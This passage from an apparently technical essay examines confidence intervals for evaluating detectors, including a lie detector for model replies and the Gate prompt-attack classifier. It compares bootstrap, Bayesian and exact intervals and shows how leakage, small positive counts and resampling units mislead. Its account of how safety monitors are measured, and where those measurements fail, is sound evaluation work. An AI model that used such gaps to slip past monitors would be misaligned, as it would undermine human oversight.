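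Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have too few examples for the central limit theorem. In their simulations of accuracy with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower still with 30 questions or fewer, and the bootstrap had similar problems. The two papers agree about test sets with thousands of examples, so for detectors the dispute mostly concerns recall, which is calculated only on the positives, often fewer than 100.

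For F1, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian interval:

1. Add one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix.
2. Draw four proportions at random from the Dirichlet distribution with these counts. This distribution produces sets of proportions that add up to 1 and are close to the observed ones when the counts are large.
3. Compute F1 from the four proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values.

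In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size, while the bootstrap intervals' coverage was too low. The comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the main simulations drew the true proportions from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior. Positives made up half of the examples on average, far more than in the data most detectors will be run on. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem.

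Anglin's similar remedy adds one example to each cell of the confusion matrix and then bootstraps as usual. With 10% positives, this raised coverage for F1 to about 95% in almost all conditions.

The methods agree when there is plenty of data. For the original lie detector, the Bayesian interval is also 0.52 to 0.66. They disagree about a test of 1,000 replies with three lies, where the detector catches all three and raises three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67:

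| Method | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap, F1 set to 0 in resamples without lies | 0.00–1.00 |
| Bootstrap, resamples without lies dropped | 0.29–1.00 |
| Bootstrap, class counts fixed | 0.46–1.00 |
| Exact interval for F*, converted to F1 | 0.21–0.94 |
| Bayesian | 0.27–0.86 |

The added counts have a large effect here, changing recall from three out of three to four out of five. None of these intervals would help a team decide whether to use the detector, and the solution is to collect more examples of lies.

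### The intervals in the Gate evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa report a bootstrap interval for each of Gate's headline metrics. They divide the 12,111 prompts into cells by source and label, for example the attacks in one dataset. They then resample 10,000 times, each time drawing as many prompts from every cell as it originally had, so that small classes don't disappear.

From the published recall and false positive rate, such an interval for the headline F1 of 97.4% would be about half a percentage point wide. It is this narrow partly because of what it holds fixed:

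- the 16 datasets, and the number of attacks and harmless prompts from each;
- the five classifiers that produced the predictions;
- the threshold;
- the labels.

The resampling also draws single rows, so it treats near-copies as independent prompts. The interval therefore estimates only how much the score would vary if the same classifiers were run on other prompts from the same datasets in the same proportions. It provides little information about performance on a new dataset. F1 on individual datasets in the evaluation ranges from 74.6% on ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing format, to 99.7%.

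When a competitor's published score lies inside Gate's interval, Goehausen and Sousa call the difference "within noise". The rule is sensible but ignores the uncertainty in the competitor's score. If the two scores had independent errors of the same size, a score at the edge of Gate's interval would differ from Gate's by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time.

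A second kind of interval in the evaluation is much too narrow. Some competitors had published results on fewer prompts, so Goehausen and Sousa drew subsamples of the competitor's size from Gate's results. On ILION-Bench, they drew 380 of 400 prompts and obtained an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 for Gate's F1 of 0.845. This is about the width that drawing without replacement would produce. Any two such subsamples would then have at least 360 prompts in common, so they could hardly differ. Drawing without replacement shrinks the standard error by a factor of about

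√(1 − 380/400) = 0.22.

An ordinary bootstrap of the 400 prompts would give an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.88. Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, scored 0.809, which is far below the published interval but at the lower edge of this wider one.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

A confidence interval describes sampling error around whatever the test measured, so it gives little protection against a flawed test. Comparing the lie detector with the useless nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier shows this. That classifier learned from random labels, but it can look up the answer to any test reply that has a copy in its training data.

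| Detector and test set | Measured F1 | 95% interval | True F1 on new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector, 1,000 new replies | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.59 |
| Useless detector, 1,000 new replies | 0.10 | 0.05–0.16 | 0.10 |
| Useless detector, 10,000 replies, 90% of them copies | 0.91 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.10 |
| Either detector, 1,000 honest replies and no lies | 0 or undefined | None | 0.59 or 0.10 |

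The leaky result has the narrowest interval in the table, but its F1 is the furthest from the true value. With a million replies, the interval would shrink to 0.909–0.911 without correcting the error. Resampling by group wouldn't correct it either, because the bootstrap resamples only the test set, and the error comes from copies shared between the test and training sets.

In the last row, every resample consists of honest replies, so the resamples contain no information about recall. Software may still print an interval. If the detector raises a single false alarm on the 1,000 replies, about 37% of the resamples leave that reply out. If the software sets undefined scores to 1, F1 is 1 in those resamples and 0 in the others, and the reported interval runs from 0 to 1. If the detector flags 100 of the replies, F1 is 0 in practically every resample, and the reported interval runs from 0 to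 0.

Like leakage, wrong labels shift the interval, but usually down rather than up. On the balanced set of 2,000 replies with disputed labels, a detector that made no mistakes had an F1 of 0.74, and its interval would reach no higher than about 0.76.

Even when a test has no leakage, its confidence interval can measure the wrong kind of variation. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the Llama probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.912, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because the pool has 105,000 prompts. But accuracy on the individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, and a team with a new source of prompts needs to know how much results vary between sources.

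Fomin's accuracy figures show how much the width of the interval depends on the unit resampled. The probe's mean accuracy over the 17 datasets, weighted equally, is 80.6%. Resampling prompts within each dataset gives an interval of about ±0.5 percentage points, while resampling the datasets gives one of about 73% to 88%. That wider interval is for the average over many datasets like these. Accuracy on a single new dataset could easily fall outside it, since accuracy on 12 of these 17 did.
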